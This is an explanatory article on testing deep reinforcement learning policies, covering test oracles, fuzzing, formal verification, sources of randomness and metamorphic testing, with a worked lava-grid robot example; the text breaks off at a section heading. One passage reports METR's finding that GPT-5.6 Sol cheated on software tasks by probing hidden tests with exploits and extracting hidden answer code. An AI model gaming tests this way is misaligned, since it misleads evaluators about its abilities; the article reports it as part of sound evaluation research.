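# Testing deep reinforcement learning policies: why evaluation is hard and what test suites can show

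## Policies, environments and test runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score called the reward. Repeated training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to teach programs to play Go, Dota and Atari games and to control robots, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory tutorial, describes. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network encodes that rule, and nobody can read it off the network's weights, so testing a policy means choosing situations, running the policy in them and judging what happens.

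### A robot beside lava

A small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot has to cross two rows of slippery tiles to reach a goal on the right. A wall runs along the back row and closes off the left end, and lava runs along the edge row.

```
wall   wall   wall   wall
 B3     B2     B1    goal
 E3     E2     E1    goal
lava   lava   lava   wall
```

Each tile shows the number of moves to the goal if nothing goes wrong. The robot starts on E3 and can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays in place. This slip rule comes from the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard practice environment in which the chance of moving as intended is adjustable and is 1/3 by default. Lava is a common hazard in such grids. *RLang* (2022), a paper on giving agents partial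 knowledge of their world, has a six-by-six grid with four lava pits, where falling into one gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +1. The robot here gets the same rewards, and 0 for every other step.

Such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an environment. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the robot, P(E3, right, E2) is 0.8, while P(E3, right, B3) and P(E3, right, lava) are both 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, counts everything outside the decision maker as part of the environment, so if worn wheels make the robot slide, the wheels are part of the environment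 too.

An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, where the process stops. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) divides terminal states into goal states, where the agent has completed its task, and unsafe states, such as lava, which count as safety violations. Many environments also end an episode after a fixed number of steps. The limit in *Frozen Lake* is 100 steps on its smallest map.

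A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions, and the agent draws one at random. Two deterministic policies will do for the robot:

- The direct policy moves right on every tile.
- The cautious policy moves up from the edge row and right along the back row.

The cautious robot can never touch the lava. When it tries to move up from an edge tile, it can only slip left or right, and when it slips down from the back row, it lands on an edge tile and moves up again. However, it is slower than the direct robot, taking four steps to cross instead of three when neither slips, and about 5.3 on average when slips are included.

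A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. A clean crossing under the direct policy gives the trace ⟨E3, right, 0, E2, right, 0, E1, right, +1, goal⟩. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If the policy were stochastic and chose "right" with probability 0.9, each step would have probability 0.9 × 0.8, and the same trace would have probability 0.37.

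The return is the total reward of an episode. Tappler and colleagues use the discounted form, the sum of γ^t · r_t over the steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct robot's clean crossing earns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the cautious robot's 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so discounting favours faster crossings. Because the return varies from one episode to the next, the goal of training is to maximise the expected return, the average over all possible traces weighted by probability.

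### What "deep" adds

A table with six rows could hold the robot's whole policy, but tables quickly become impractical as environments grow. Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Each input to these agents consists of four consecutive greyscale screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. No table could list an action for every possible input, so a neural network computes its output from the numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training adjusts the weights.

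The images come in groups of four because a single image cannot show whether Mario is jumping or landing. An observation, such as these images, may leave out parts of the state, which is the complete description of the world. Papers often call both a "state", which is usually harmless, but a policy can respond only to what its observation contains.

In some agents, the network outputs a probability for each action. In others, it estimates each action's Q-value, which is the return to expect if the agent takes that action in the current state and then follows a given policy, ideally the best one. These agents take the action with the highest estimate. The Mario agents work this way, as do the agents tested on two simple control tasks in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022).

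A tester can also turn a stochastic policy into a deterministic one by always taking its most likely action. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* to make their tests repeatable. However, the test may then not show how the stochastic policy behaves. Suppose a stochastic robot policy moves right along the back row and, on edge tiles, chooses "up" with probability 0.51 and "right" with probability 0.49. Always taking the most likely action gives the cautious policy, which never touches lava, but the stochastic policy slides into the lava on its first move in 4.9% of episodes.

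### The parts of a test

To test a policy, a tester puts it in a state, lets it act for a set number of steps, and applies a rule to decide whether the run passed. The paper *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), about a testing tool of the same name, gives the example of a policy that lands a spaceship. The test starts the ship at high altitude with little fuel, and the run passes if the ship lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

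A test case consists of a starting situation and a rule for how long the policy then acts. Papers specify the starting situation in different ways. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses the initial configuration of the environment and changes nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. Betten and colleagues use a state and a key that fixes every random event in the simulator. If the policy is deterministic, the same test case then always ends the same way. Tappler and colleagues use a sequence of actions, which the tester plays from the initial state before the policy takes over. In a slippery world, the same sequence can lead to different states. For example, "up, right" from E3 brings the robot to B2 in only 65% of attempts.

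A test suite is a set of test cases chosen by a stated rule, for example one for each edge tile.

The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passes or fails. Betten and colleagues write it as a function that takes a trace and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. In Tappler and colleagues' safety tests, a run fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within l steps of taking over, and passes otherwise. Choosing an oracle means deciding which outcomes count as failures. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) reports experiments on five-by-five grids with one lava cell, one goal cell and a limit of fifty steps. It reports separately how often the agent reached the goal and how often it reached the lava, and on test grids it treats running out of time as an acceptable failure and reaching lava as an unacceptable one. An agent that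 avoids the lava but runs out of time before reaching the goal would pass an oracle that checks only for lava and fail one that requires reaching the goal.

The failure rate of a policy on a test case is the probability that a run of that test case fails. For the robot, this can be calculated exactly. Under the direct policy from E3, the robot slides into the lava on its first step with probability 0.1, on its second with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and on its third with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. These probabilities add up to 0.244. Including the rarer traces in which the robot slips up to the back row and down again raises the failure rate to about 0.253, or roughly one crossing in four.

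The failure rate depends on the test length l. It is 10% if the test stops after one step, 18% after two and 24.5% after three. A short test can make a policy look safer than it is, so Tappler and colleagues advise setting l considerably larger than the length of the shortest path to the next unsafe state. They used 40 steps in their Mario experiments.

The failure rate also depends on the starting tile. The direct policy fails in 25% of runs from E3, 10% from E1 and about 1% from B1. If the tester picks one of the six starting tiles uniformly at random, the overall failure rate is 10.6%. A policy's failure rate is therefore defined only for a specific test case or distribution of test cases.

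Nobody can calculate this sum for Mario because its transition probabilities haven't been written down. Tappler and colleagues therefore run each test case several times and report the relative frequency of fails as an estimate of the failure rate.

Choosing test cases by hand is slow, so testers often automate it by fuzzing, which means generating many test inputs by random change and usually keeping the promising ones to change further. The technique comes from ordinary software testing, where people have used it on operating-system kernels and communication protocols. Methods for fuzzing policies differ in what they change. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) pick a state from a collection of initial states, alter it slightly and run the agent from there. In a driving simulator, a state might be the positions of the agent's car and the cars around it. Tappler and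 colleagues fuzz action sequences. They start with a sequence that completes the task, then insert, remove, change or append actions. For the robot, that might turn "up, right, right, right" into "up, right, up, right, right".

### Two questions about a trained policy

Tappler and colleagues test whether a trained agent avoids safety violations and whether it performs well from a wide variety of states. Their safety tests start the agent in or near boundary states, where one action can make a safety violation unavoidable. Their performance tests start it in many different states and compare its reward with that of fuzzed action sequences.

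Other authors make much the same distinction. Zolfagharian and colleagues separate functional faults, where an episode contains a state that breaks a requirement, from reward faults, where the total reward falls below a chosen threshold. A driverless car that runs a stop sign commits a functional fault, though it may earn more reward by arriving sooner. A car that drives along a highway at only 25 miles per hour without hitting anything still has a reward fault. In work by He and colleagues, safety testing looks for crashes and broken constraints, and optimality testing looks for starting states from which another agent earns more reward than the agent under test.

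A well-designed reward can give a low score to a policy that keeps falling into lava, but whether it does depends on numbers the designer picks before training. Suppose the designer wants the robot to be fast and subtracts 0.2 for every step, keeps the +1 for reaching the goal, and gives no penalty for lava, just as *Frozen Lake* by default gives 0 for falling into a hole. Without discounting, the direct policy then has an expected return of about 0.13 and the cautious policy about −0.05, so the direct policy scores higher even though it burns the robot in a quarter of its crossings. With a penalty of 1 for lava, the direct policy drops to about −0.12 while the cautious policy, which never falls in, stays at −0.05, and the order reverses. The failure rates are 25% and zero under both reward schemes.

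## Why trained policies are hard to evaluate

The lava robot's failure rates could be calculated because its world has six tiles with known transition probabilities and each of its policies can be described in a sentence. Someone testing a deep policy rarely has any of these advantages. Each of the difficulties below weakens a different conclusion.

### No rules to read

In an ordinary program, a tester can read in the source code that every speed above some limit takes the same branch, and can therefore generalize from one test to many inputs. A policy network's weights contain no line like "brake if the obstacle is within 40 metres", and the only way to find out what the network does with an input is to compute the output. If a Mario agent clears a gap, it does not logically follow that it would clear the same gap with Mario one pixel further left. The tester expects the same result and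 is usually right, but bases that expectation only on experience with networks.

A tester's options depend on their access to the agent, which Zolfagharian and colleagues divide into three levels. A black-box tester has neither the network's internals nor its training data, and can only put the policy in a state and watch what it does. A data-box tester also has the training data, and can look up which situations the agent met while learning and where it went wrong. Zolfagharian and colleagues built their testing tool, STARLA, as a data-box method because testers of another company's agent often have the data without the internals. STARLA uses machine-learning models to predict which episodes will contain a fault, and steers its search towards them. A white-box tester has the internals too, and can compute which small change to an input would change the agent's action, record which neurons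 a test activates, or try to prove properties of the policy. With the source code, a white-box tester can also look for programming errors, though correct code can still produce a bad policy.

These levels leave out access to the environment, which can matter just as much. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) query the policy for its action in chosen states, but they also need a complete MDP of the environment. Their algorithm assumes first the worst possible action and then the best in every state it hasn't queried, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of staying safe. It then queries the states where the choice of action matters most and recalculates the bounds.

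This method works well for the cautious robot because three queries, rather than six, are enough to prove its policy safe from every tile. Once the tester knows that the robot moves up on all three edge tiles, the robot's choices on the back row no longer matter, because even the worst of them can only return it to an edge tile. The proof requires a map of the environment, which some testers don't have. For very large state spaces, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and query only a fraction of each group, which can miss unsafe behaviour.

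### Proofs about the network

A tester who has the policy's weights might hope to prove that the policy is safe instead of testing it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole runs.

To prove a property of single decisions, a verifier checks whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, the inputs are all sensor readings within some noise bound, and "forward" must never get the highest score. An exact verifier searches for a counterexample, but the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of non-linear units in the network. A faster kind of verifier computes bounds on the outputs. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the property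 holds. If they don't, they may be too loose, so the verifier splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again, which can also take exponentially many attempts.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks on which verification tools compete. The largest has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images, and the properties to be verified concern small changes to the pixels of one image at a time. The networks closest to control are far smaller. Those for aircraft collision avoidance each have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and those in two benchmarks on certifying controllers each have between 275 and 4,000 parameters.

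Finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action is harder still. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues reproduce, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a small collision-avoidance problem. An approximate method covered 91% of the unsafe inputs in 13 seconds, but it covered only 75% in 85 seconds on the practice task Lunar Lander.

Even a complete set of proofs about single decisions wouldn't show that a run ends well. To show that, a verifier has to use the network and the equations of motion to compute, step by step, the set of all states the system could reach. It slightly overestimates this set at each step so that no reachable state is left out, and the excess tends to grow with the length of the run.

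*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth yearly comparison of tools for this problem. Four tools attempted twelve benchmarks, with essentially the same results as in 2025. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. One controller, trained by reinforcement learning and with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, docks a spacecraft and must stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds. It behaved well in simulation, but no tool could prove it safe for the full range of starting velocities. In one tool, the computed set of possible states grew uncontrollably, and another tool succeeded only after the range was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to the speed limit, which is a non-linear condition, than to the network.

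Verification time also depends on more than network size in another of their benchmarks, where two controllers with the same architecture steer a robot around an obstacle. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states to make it robust.

Still, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (*Closing the Loop*, 2026) call scalability the central obstacle. On discrete-time versions of these benchmarks, their tool certified six of the eight instances whose specifications hold. None of the tools they compared, including their own, could handle the docking task or a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Two tools in the ARCH comparison did verify the quadrotor in continuous time, one in 33 seconds and the other in just under an hour.

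All the closed-loop results rely on equations for the environment. Marzari and colleagues list unknown dynamics as an open problem, along with policies that have memory, Transformer networks and teams of agents. Proof is therefore a realistic aim for a small controller in a well-described environment, but testing is the only remaining option for a policy that plays a video game from its screen images.

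### Four sources of chance

Chance enters a test from the environment, the policy, the training run and the test generator, and it matters which one is at work.

When the environment's transitions are random, a policy can pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next. The direct robot gets across from E3 three times out of four, so a single pass is weak evidence that it crosses reliably. More runs reduce the margin of error in the estimated pass rate. Fixing the simulator's random events, as Betten and colleagues do, makes the result repeatable, but the result then applies only to one sequence of slips.

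The policy may also act at random, either because it samples its actions or because it breaks ties between actions of equal value. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* gives ties as a reason to run every test case several times. Pass and fail counts don't separate this randomness from the environment's, and the same repetitions average out both. But a tester who switches off the policy's randomness may be testing a different policy from the one people will use. Zolfagharian and colleagues assume a deterministic policy because many safety-critical fields don't accept randomised actions. That assumption is reasonable for those fields, but it doesn't help with testing a policy that still samples its actions in use.

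The training seed affects claims about a training method, but not the failure rate of a finished policy, whose weights no longer change. Suppose a method produces the cautious policy in seven training runs out of ten and the direct policy in the other three. The average failure rate from E3 is then 7.6%, though none of the ten policies fails at that rate. Someone who tested only one of them would report either zero or 25%. For the same reason, test results don't carry over to a retrained policy, even if the code is identical.

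When a test generator picks situations at random, claims about the whole range of situations depend partly on which ones it picks. Suppose a generator picks two different tiles out of the six as starting points for the direct policy, whose failure rate over all six is 10.6%. One time in five, both tiles are on the back row, and their average failure rate is between 2% and 4%. Equally often, both are on the edge row, and the average is between 14% and 22%. More runs from the same two tiles won't correct this. Testers can either draw more tiles or limit the claim to the suite, which still allows a fair comparison between two policies. Similarly, if two search methods have each run only once, one may have found more failures than the other by chance.

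### Errors that surface late

A tester can check an image classifier one picture at a time, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect the next. Each action a policy takes, however, can affect all its later inputs. If a policy makes a fatal mistake with probability ε at each step, the probability of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.1%, the policy fails in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps. This formula assumes that errors are independent, but a small mistake can take the agent into situations it seldom met in training, where the next mistake is more likely. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still violate safety over a long run.

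The decisive mistake can also come well before the failure. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 60 metres away, with no room to swerve and brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it must start braking within one second. If the policy waits two seconds and then brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the obstacle about 1.2 seconds later at 14 metres per second. At ten decisions per second, the last dozen decisions before the crash are all correct, and the last chance to avoid it came about 22 decisions before impact. Between that last chance and the impact, the car is in what *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* calls a bad state, one from which every policy ends in a safety violation. An oracle that looks for collisions records the moment of impact, and someone who studies only the final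 second of the trace will see the policy braking correctly.

Because of these delays, a test has to run for many steps. With four actions to choose from, there are about 10^24 possible sequences of 40 steps, too many to try them all. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that running realistic simulators takes a lot of computing power, and that recordings from real systems are a poor substitute because unsafe states are hard to capture.

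### What the reward leaves out

The return is the easiest thing to measure because the environment provides a reward at every step. But a policy with a high return can still have a functional fault. For example, if the reward favors arriving sooner, a driving policy can earn a higher return by running stop signs.

Zolfagharian and colleagues use the running example of a car on a highway. The car earns +1 for each time step above 60 miles per hour and −1 for each step below, and the episode ends after ten seconds or when the car collides with something. They set τ, the threshold for a reward fault, at 100. Suppose the car acts 20 times a second. If it drives above 60 for eight seconds and then crashes, the crash is a functional fault, but the car has earned 160, so there is no reward fault. If it drives safely below 60 for the full ten seconds, it earns −200, which is a reward fault without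 a functional fault. Subtracting 50 for a crash would still leave the first car with 110, above the threshold. Zolfagharian and colleagues note more generally that an episode containing an unsafe action can earn an acceptable reward even when unsafe actions are penalized.

Averaging over many episodes doesn't solve the problem, because policies with very different failure rates can have the same mean return. If q is the failure rate, G the average return of the runs that pass and B the average return of the runs that fail, the mean return is (1 − q)G + qB, so differences in G or B can offset a difference in q.

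The lava robot shows that two policies can have the same mean return but differ in safety. Suppose the penalty per step is still 0.2 and the goal still gives +1, but the penalty for lava is 0.737. From E3, the direct policy then takes 3.08 steps on average and falls in with probability 0.253, so its mean return is 0.747 − 0.2 × 3.08 − 0.737 × 0.253 ≈ −0.05. The cautious policy takes 5.27 steps on average and always reaches the goal, so its mean return is 1 − 0.2 × 5.27 ≈ −0.05. Even a million episodes would not separate the two policies by their means. The individual returns would, since a fall on the first step gives a return of −0.94, but a report that gives only the mean omits them. How closely reward and safety are correlated in a given group of agents therefore has to be measured.

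A score of −0.05 is also hard to judge without knowing the best possible score. In a world of six tiles, a tester can work out the best policy, which is to move up on E3 and right everywhere else. Its mean return is −0.03, so both robots are close to the maximum, even though a clean three-step crossing earns 0.4. The best policy for this reward still ends in the lava in 5% of crossings. Without calculating the maximum, a tester might set τ at 0.1, which no policy can reach.

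Nobody can do the same calculation for Mario. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* lists the need to estimate the optimal policy's performance as a separate difficulty, and uses fuzzed action sequences as a stand-in. If a sequence earns more on average than the policy from the same state, the policy isn't optimal there. If no sequence does, that doesn't show the policy is good, because the sequences may be poor.

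## Deciding whether a failed run is the policy's fault

When a test run ends with the robot in the lava, the last state of the trace doesn't show whether the policy was at fault. The policy may have made a mistake, as the direct policy does when it walks along the edge from E3 although it could have moved up to the back row. The robot may have slipped even though the policy chose the safest action available. Or the test may have started in a state where no action could prevent failure, as when a car that needs 40 metres to stop starts 30 metres from an obstacle.

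To tell these cases apart, a tester has to know how well the policy could have done, and in most environments nobody knows that. Software testers call the general form of this difficulty the oracle problem. They can't specify exactly what a program should do, so they have nothing to check its output against. Gross and colleagues describe the same problem for policies.

### Bad states and nearly hopeless ones

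The car 30 metres from the obstacle starts in a bad state, one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A test from there gives no information about the agent, because any agent would fail. Tappler and colleagues therefore start their boundary tests from states on a reference trace, which is found by search and completes the task. No state on that trace can be bad, because at least one sequence of actions leads from each state to the goal.

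The definition excludes states where failure is almost certain but not guaranteed. Suppose the robot stands at one end of a bridge a single tile wide, with a wall behind it, lava along both sides and the goal at the far end. Each step forward has a 0.2 probability of sliding the robot into the lava, and stepping back or pushing against the wall is just as dangerous. The best policy is to keep going, which gets the robot across n tiles with probability 0.8^n. On a bridge of 21 tiles, this policy fails 99.1% of the time. The start of the bridge isn't a bad state, because some crossings succeed, but a failure from there is almost no evidence against the policy.

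A search can put such a bridge on its reference trace. The algorithm in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* repeats each action enough times to be reasonably sure of seeing its rarest outcome, which takes 22 tries if that outcome has a probability of 0.1 and the tester wants 90% confidence. It then continues from outcomes that aren't unsafe, so it would cross the bridge by continuing from a successful try at each step. A flawless policy tested from the near end would then fail almost every run.

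*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) decides whether a policy is at fault by comparing two failure rates. P(π, s) is the failure rate of policy π from state s, and P\*(s) is the lowest failure rate that any policy can achieve from s. The state s is a bug in π if P(π, s) > P\*(s). At the start of the long bridge, P\* is 0.991, and a policy that always moves forward has no bug there because its failure rate is also 0.991. On tile E3 of the lava grid, P\* is 0 because the cautious policy never falls in, so E3 is a bug in the direct policy, which has a failure rate of 0.253. In a bad state, P\* is 1, so no policy can have a bug there.

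Under this definition, a bug is a starting state, not a crash or a single action. For the car that waited two seconds to brake, the state 60 metres from the obstacle is a bug, but the state at 20 metres isn't, since by then every policy crashes. A tester who started only from 20 metres would find no bug in a policy that always brakes too late. The definition also sets no minimum difference between the two failure rates, so a policy that falls off the long bridge 99.2% of the time has a bug there too. A tester therefore needs to know how large the difference is.

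Testers usually don't know P\*. Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning, as *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) points out, and calculating P\* exactly takes a complete model of the environment. Without such a model, testers use oracles that need less knowledge.

### Rules applied to a single run

The simplest oracle is a safety rule, which checks the trace for a forbidden event. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses one rule for each of three environments. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and a run counts as a crash if the robot falls within 300 steps. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a run counts as a crash if the car hasn't reached the top within 200 steps. In the driving simulator CARLA,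 a run counts as a crash if the car collides or hasn't reached its destination within 200 steps, so the crash total doesn't distinguish late arrivals from collisions.

A safety rule can identify a failure without showing whether the policy could have avoided it. Eniser and colleagues measured how many failures were unavoidable in LunarLander, where a craft has to land on its two legs on uneven ground. Their policy averaged 175 points out of a possible 200. They started it from states reached by random walks, then searched for ways to avoid failure from the states where it failed. At least half of the failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bug would have overstated the number of bugs at least twofold.

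The reward threshold that Zolfagharian and colleagues use to define reward faults also applies to single runs, but the best achievable return depends on where a run starts. In Highway, a driving game built by Eniser and colleagues, reaching the end of the road earns 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, even the best run over the full road has a discounted return of only about 30. A threshold of 25 would suit a full-length drive, but a car that started halfway could take more than twice as long as necessary and still pass.

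Sometimes the tester has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

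METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts:

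| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Discarding the disputed runs left METR without any data on several informative long tasks, and the confidence interval became enormous. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time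 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but longer tasks don't settle how to score a run in which the model cheats.

### Comparison with a second policy

If another policy succeeds where the tested one failed, the task was at least possible. Comparing policies this way is a form of differential testing, in which software testers run two programs on the same input and investigate any disagreement. Kang and colleagues use it to screen the inputs that their fuzzing programs generate, because some might be impossible for any policy. Each CARLA input consists of 66 numbers that set such things as the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and nobody could check by hand whether every combination is feasible. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if an independently trained validation policy completes the task from the same input.

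The validation policies were chosen for their low failure rates. On random tests, they failed 0% of the time in MountainCar, 0% in BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA, compared with 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% for the policies under test.

In a deterministic environment, this check never reports an unavoidable failure as a bug. If the validation policy succeeds even once from an input, P\* is 0 from that input, so the tested policy's failure is a bug. According to Eniser and colleagues, BipedalWalker is random only in the shape of the ground and the initial forces in the robot's joints. The same reasoning therefore applies to BipedalWalker as long as the test input fixes both.

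However, the check can miss bugs. When both policies crash, Kang and colleagues discard the crash, whether the input was impossible or the two policies share a weakness. In random CARLA tests, the validation policy fails 2.5% of the time and the tested policy 7.2%, so the check discards at most 2.5/7.2, or 35%, of the tested policy's crashes. If the two policies failed independently, it would discard only 2.5% of them.

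Neither figure applies to fuzzed inputs, because a fuzzer looks for difficult situations, and a policy that never fails on random inputs may well fail on those. Kang and colleagues don't report how many crashes they discarded. The missing count also matters when comparing fuzzers, because a fuzzer that mostly finds inputs hard enough to make both policies fail has more of its crashes discarded than one that finds easier inputs.

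In a random environment, a policy can also fail the check without being at fault. Suppose the best policy has to cross a bridge of three tiles, where it falls with probability 0.488, and a second copy of it serves as the validation policy. In 25% of tests (0.488 × 0.512), the tested copy falls and the validation copy gets across. The tester would count these as valid crashes, although no policy could do better. Repeated runs solve this problem. If the validation policy's true failure rate from an input is lower than the tested policy's, P\* must be lower too, and the input is a bug by Eniser and colleagues' definition. The two copies have the same failure rate, so the apparent difference disappears with enough runs.

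### Making the task easier

A tester without a second policy can use metamorphic testing, another technique from ordinary software, which checks whether a program's outputs on related inputs are consistent with each other. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. It must return the same result for (a, b) and (b, a), whatever the right answer is. Gross and colleagues write such a metamorphic relation as an implication, in which a stated relation between inputs x and y requires a stated relation between the program's outputs on them. A violation proves an error, but the absence of violations doesn't prove correctness, since a program that returned 7 for every sum would also pass the addition test.

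Testers of driving networks have used rules that relate one decision to another, such as that the car should go 25% slower in rain. Someone has to know the right rule, and such a rule doesn't check how the rest of the drive turns out. Eniser and colleagues compare the outcomes of whole runs instead. In Highway, the agent's car changes speed and lane to avoid the traffic on a two-lane road. If the tester removes one of the cars ahead, any driving that avoided a crash before would still avoid one, so the new situation is no harder. If the policy now crashes more often, it is making avoidable mistakes.

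In formal terms, a state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy used from s, there is a policy for t that succeeds whenever the one from s does, whatever the simulator's random events. It follows that P\*(t) can't be higher than P\*(s). Now suppose the tested policy crashes in 10% of runs from s and 30% from t. Then

P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) = 0.10 < 0.30 = P(π, t)

and t is a bug. At least 20 percentage points of the failure rate from t are avoidable, and the tester has learned this without calculating P\* for either state.

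Eniser and colleagues designed relaxations by hand for three games. They removed cars in Highway, lowered the ground in LunarLander to give the craft more time, and smoothed the ground in BipedalWalker. To judge a state, they reversed these changes to generate up to 500 slightly harder versions and checked whether the policy did better on any of them. The changes had to be small, because a policy that fails in one situation will seldom succeed in a much harder one. The proof also requires that the easier version is in fact easier, which is nearly self-evident when a car is removed but only a plausible assumption when the ground is smoothed.

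They dealt with random outcomes either by estimating each failure rate from 50 runs or by fixing the simulator's random seed, so that a policy had exactly one possible run from each state. With a fixed seed, a failed run is a seed-bug if some other policy would have succeeded under the same seed. Fixing the seed is much faster, but it means judging the policy with hindsight. On a bridge of one tile, the best policy steps forward at once and falls 20% of the time. Under some of the seeds where it falls, the robot would have survived by pushing against the wall for one step and then crossing, even though that plan fails 36% of the time overall. Those falls count as seed-bugs, although the policy chose correctly.

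Eniser and colleagues ran each experiment eight times for 24 hours. In Highway, where they could also calculate the exact answers, they found 553.2 bugs on average by comparing estimated failure rates, against 588.7 by the exact method. With fixed seeds, they found 71.2 of 79.8 seed-bugs, meaning bugs identified under a single fixed seed. The fixed-seed totals are much smaller because the policy often happened to survive under the one seed chosen. In LunarLander, 98% of the seed-bugs were also bugs when they compared failure rates over 50 runs, so fixing the seed rarely produced false bugs there.

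A simpler oracle flags a state if the policy survives a harder version but picks a different first action in the easier version. It found only 40.3 true seed-bugs in Highway, because it compares only first actions and the fatal mistake can come later in the run.

The figure of 553.2 may include false alarms. Eniser and colleagues treat every reported bug as genuine because of their proof, but the proof concerns exact failure rates, and they estimated the rates from 50 runs. Suppose the policy fails in 5 of 50 runs from some state and has a true failure rate of 20% on every harder version. The chance of 4 or fewer failures in 50 runs on any one harder version is about 2%. Over 500 versions, at least one such result is almost certain, and the oracle would then report a bug without good evidence. Eniser and colleagues leave statistical confidence bounds to future work. Fixed seeds avoid this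 problem because each run has only one possible outcome.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* replaces the handmade relaxations with automatic ones in classical planning, where a written model lists the available actions and their effects. The method looks for pairs of states s and t where every move from s has a counterpart from t, and the two resulting states form another such pair. If the tester has only a simulator instead of a written model, someone still has to devise the relaxations by hand.

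Even a perfect relaxation can't expose a policy that is consistently reckless. If a tester makes the lava grid easier by replacing one lava tile with wall, the direct policy falls in less often, and replacing a second tile lowers its failure rate further. The policy never does worse on the easier grid, so the oracle reports no bug, even though the policy fails a quarter of its crossings from E3 on the original grid. Comparing it with the cautious policy would expose the problem, because the cautious policy gets across from E3 every time.

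## How many runs a failure rate needs

When chance affects the outcome, repeating a test case is like tossing a coin with an unknown bias p, the failure rate. If every run draws fresh random events, the runs are independent, and the probability of exactly k failures in n runs is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k runs fail. The natural estimate of p is the fraction k/n, but with few runs it can be badly wrong. A policy that fails 10% of the time passes ten runs in a row with probability 0.9^10, or 35%.

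### What ten runs show

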